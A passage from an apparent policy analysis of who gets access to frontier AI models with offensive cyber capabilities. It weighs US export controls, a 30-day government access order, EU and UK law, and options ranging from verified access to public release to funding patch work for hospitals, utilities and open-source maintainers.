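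Little is known about uptake. OpenAI said at the launch that thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces already used Daybreak, but these included security companies, defence organisations and police forces. It gives detailed figures for its open-source work but not for how much of the $1 billion small organisations have used. After attacks on American water systems, it had offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits and help. OpenAI says staff used this to find and fix faults while the water kept running.

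If 200,000 organisations shared the $1 billion, each would get $5,000. That number of recipients seems realistic, since Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need such tools. Credits can't pay for a night shift to install patches or for a replacement pump controller. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) lists budget, manpower and time as the long-standing shortages, and credits directly relieve only the first. The credits also cost OpenAI less than their face value and may turn recipients into paying customers.

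The training may therefore matter more than the credits. OpenAI is running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) to teach a first group of local governments and water systems to check findings and organise repairs. MS-ISAC provides shared cyber defences to thousands of public bodies. In April, IAPS had urged Congress to restore MS-ISAC's federal funding.

Some small firms can get better protection without special access by moving their data to a large cloud provider. CSIS observes that they then get much the same defences as the provider's biggest customers, although their own connection to the cloud remains a weak point. Moving data to the cloud doesn't protect physical equipment, such as a water company's pumps.

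### Independent researchers

Independent researchers lack money as well as permission. IAPS calculated that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to run as Opus 4.6, and doubted that these researchers would spend thousands of dollars looking for flaws in projects that pay little or nothing for reports. Even approved researchers face restrictions, because Anthropic's tier for individuals does not cover writing exploits and OpenAI's lower tier hardly reduces refusals of advanced requests.

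OpenAI has given some help through its trusted-access scheme. Its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names vulnerability researchers and open-source security teams among the first participants. Researchers without access can also get some of the same results from public models. Aspen Digital, the technology policy programme of the Aspen Institute, describes how Niels Provos, a security engineer, used a harness and ordinary Claude models to reproduce some of Mythos Preview's findings. Researchers who can build such a harness lose less by being excluded.

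### Countries outside the gate

Woodward and Rogoyski extend Murphy and Stone's idea of trailing-edge organisations to whole countries. A country falls behind if those attacking it have a leading model and its defenders can't get one because of price, a lack of computing power or another government's decision. Company terms already exclude some countries. Anthropic bars Chinese-controlled firms, and Mosk's comparison suggests that the barred firms find and publish fewer flaws as a result.

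In June, American export rules briefly cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A Commerce Department letter of 12 June required a licence for use by any foreign person, even one working legally in the United States, and led Anthropic to suspend both models. Legal commentators cited by Woodward and Rogoyski consider this the first time export controls have been applied to accessing a running AI model, rather than to chip shipments or transfers of model weights. The department published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5.

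Foreign customers received no notice and usually had no contractual remedy. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this risk to relying on GPS. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis, so Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with the United States.

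Few countries could do the same with AI. The cost of training a leading model has been multiplying by 2 to 3.5 each year, and the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power. At that rate, if a leading model cost $1 billion to train today, one trained in two years would cost between $4 billion and about $12 billion. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend cheaper forms of independence. Governments can negotiate guarantees of access, run models on domestic hardware, share computing power with their neighbours and keep open-weight models in reserve.

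The reserve is the quickest of these to arrange, and an export order cannot take away a copy that a hospital has already downloaded. But the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and Beijing could restrict future ones. Woodward and Rogoyski also accept that basic security failings still cause most break-ins, so the danger of losing access is mostly a future one. For now, a country with unpatched hospitals would gain more by patching them than by getting a contract for the best model.

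OpenAI has since offered access to governments friendly to the United States. In September, it offered Daybreak to Ukraine, whose response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, enough for 3,000 full attempts on AISI's simulated company network. This heavy use does not show how many flaws NATO has fixed.

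### What Washington has requested, required and blocked

The main American policy is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The government can also help developers choose the trusted partners who get the model next. The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing AI models.

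| 2026 | Measure | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Up to 30 days of government access to covered models | Voluntary |
| 12 June | Licence required for foreign use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding, lifted on 30 June |
| Late June | Controlled release of GPT-5.6 until CAISI had tested it | Negotiated, according to reports cited by Aspen Digital |
| 14 July | Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws | Voluntary for companies |
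| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act and Frontier Act, which would let officials restrict or shut down dangerous models | Proposed in Congress |

The government used export law to block two models ten days after calling its framework voluntary. TechTarget questions whether a company that sells to federal agencies can freely decline a review, and the June letter gives every developer another reason to cooperate. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have agreed to let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems.

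The order's text places the 30-day period before release to *trusted partners*, so it can delay the defenders' head start as well as the public launch. Many summaries omit this detail and describe the period as a review before release. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. Ninety days is longer than the 63 days between Glasswing's launch and Fable 5's release. A long government review makes sense for a model that the developer might otherwise release to everyone, but it is harder to justify when the next users are the people who repair operating systems.

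The National Security Agency has a conflict of interest here. CSIS notes that American security agencies have sometimes kept zero-days for intelligence work instead of reporting them. An agency that gets a model first could do the same with the flaws it finds, unless the agreed limits on use prevent it. CAISI, which tests models for the Commerce Department, has no intelligence mission and publishes some of its results. The day after the order, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed making CAISI the government's main institution for frontier AI safety.

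The order addresses repair but provides no new money. It tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also asks budget officials whether existing grants could support AI that detects vulnerabilities, although detection is already the fastest part of the work. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate searches for vulnerabilities and prioritise patches. Aspen Digital welcomes the clearinghouse but finds little public detail on how it will check patches or help organisations that can't afford to install them.

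CISA's directive 26-04, which implements part of the order, deals more directly with installing patches. It requires civilian federal agencies to first patch flaws that are exposed to the internet, that attackers already exploit, that attackers can exploit automatically, or that would cause severe damage if exploited. It does not bind hospitals or water companies.

### Britain and the European Union

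Britain's AISI can test some leading models before release, as it did with Fable 5's safeguards, and publishes many of its findings. These tests show officials what is coming but do not give British hospitals access to the models. The National Cyber Security Centre argues that defenders must adopt AI at least as quickly as attackers do. Its published plan, Cyber Shield, would use some AI agents to look for weaknesses in systems and others to defend those systems. On 22 June the heads of the cyber agencies of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand urged company boards to prepare within months, not years.

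The EU relies more on law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm and to report serious incidents. The European Commission can request access to a model to evaluate it. From 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act gives makers of software and connected devices 24 hours to report a flaw after learning that attackers are exploiting it. From December 2027, they must also provide security updates throughout a product's support period. This makes vendors pay for repairs, whereas American policy mostly leaves this to contracts and goodwill. Neither law gives European defenders the right to use an American model.

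### Longer gates

A longer gate would give slow owners time to patch. Estimates of the median time owners take to fix exploited flaws range from 43 days (cited by Aspen Digital for flaws on CISA's list) to 87 days (found by Moody's). By either estimate, a 30-day gate would end before owners had fixed half of them. The best window in *The Oracle's Gambit* was 24 weeks, far longer than the government's 30 days. But a 24-week gate would last about as long as open-weight models currently take to catch up, and the excluded defenders would wait the whole time.

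CSIS supports a 30-day review and wants officials to meet a high standard before delaying a release any longer, partly to protect the commercial and strategic value of new models. It would make the review compulsory for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Computing power is easy to measure but a doubtful guide to danger, since CSIS itself explains that individual skills improve unpredictably as models grow. GLM-5.3 has about a ninth of Kimi K3's parameters but was better at exploits. The classified test in the June order measures cyber skill directly, but a compulsory American review of either kind would not stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights.

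CSIS gets funding from governments and companies. It also recommends more public and philanthropic money for research by non-profits, a group that includes CSIS.

### Wider verified access

OpenAI argues for giving access to many more defenders, after checking who they are. In April, one of its security policy officials said that criminal groups "don't need the most advanced frontier models to cause real harm", according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). If ordinary models are enough for attackers, restricting the best one to a small group mostly holds back defenders. The ARTEX users who chose cheap DeepSeek models fit this argument, but it applies less well to skilled groups that could use a stronger model to attack hardened systems.

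In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described a brief "defender's window" in which AI can favour defenders. In it, OpenAI asks governments to give defenders access to advanced models, and to require AI developers, hosting companies, users and businesses that deploy models to secure the systems they control. OpenAI also calls for action on older problems, such as weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. The blueprint draws on the company's own failure to contain its models in July, which is a good reason to include developers in the rules.

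OpenAI sells the access it wants governments to expand, and security rules for hosting companies would also apply to those that run rival open-weight models. More than 150 organisations joined OpenAI in signing its August open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. Many of the signatories, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. Their commercial interest may explain why tools get more attention than maintenance staff, but it does not make wider access a bad policy. OpenAI has limited its newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of customers, so it evidently accepts tight restrictions on access to some models.

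### Early public release

Public release is the only policy that needs no list of approved defenders. The curl maintainer, a hospital in Kenya and a bank in Brazil would all get the model on the same day as Microsoft, without needing proof of nationality or a US government licence. The companies would also no longer be able to choose which security firms gain an advantage. As in Commey's model, the case for public release is strongest when attackers already have an equivalent.

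Aspen Digital warns that restrictions will achieve less as open-weight models catch up, and that organisations now have to plan for losing access to the leading models. Defenders have more people, more computing power and legitimate access to their own systems, but Aspen Digital adds that none of these advantages works automatically. It asks for training and help with checking results alongside access. A public release provides neither, so the hospital gets the model on day 0 and still installs its patch on day 140, while an attacker can start at once.

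Developers can also publish a defensive tool without publishing their best model. Capital One, an American bank, has released an open-source agent that looks for defects in source code, and Cisco has released small open-weight models for verified defenders. Attackers can also use a tool that finds defects, but if it doesn't write exploits, they have more work left to do.

### Paying for repair and installation

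Aspen Digital, IAPS and CSIS all want public effort to go into repair, though CSIS combines this with model reviews. Their best argument is that repair helps no matter when a developer releases a model. A hospital that can install patches in a week instead of three months is safer whether attackers have a new model, an old one or none.

IAPS proposes grants for universities to find and fix flaws in open-source software. It also wants government-funded bug bounties like Germany's Sovereign Tech Resilience programme, which pays both the researcher who finds a flaw and the maintainer who fixes it. Paying both would help two of the excluded groups. For industrial equipment, it suggests that national laboratories and manufacturers run a version of Glasswing together. CSIS wants Congress to require, or at least reward, regular efforts to find and fix flaws. To raise standards, it also proposes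 that the federal government buy only software that meets agreed security criteria, starting six months after officials settle on them.

Aspen Digital wants CISA to publish a catalogue of models and harnesses with worked examples, and to set up a council to distribute them. It argues that people need to check models' output, and cites Glasswing participants narrowing about 23,000 possible open-source flaws to 1,587 confirmed ones. But reviewers had examined only 1,752 of the 23,000, so the confirmed number is small mostly because there were too few reviewers, which is an even better reason to pay for more of them.

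These organisations also have interests. The Aspen Institute depends on donors and brings officials and companies together, so a new council suits how it works. IAPS studies AI risk and has more influence when governments consider that risk urgent. Neither sells models or security software, so their case for spending on repair is somewhat more credible than a vendor's case for more tools.

Spending on repairs is also slow. Congress has to approve the money, agencies have to hire people who are already scarce, and CSIS expects old industrial systems to need expensive custom work. A utility that wins a grant this winter may not replace its equipment before open-weight models match GPT-6 Astra. In the meantime, it could use the money for measures that work without a patch, such as disconnecting its pump controls from the internet.
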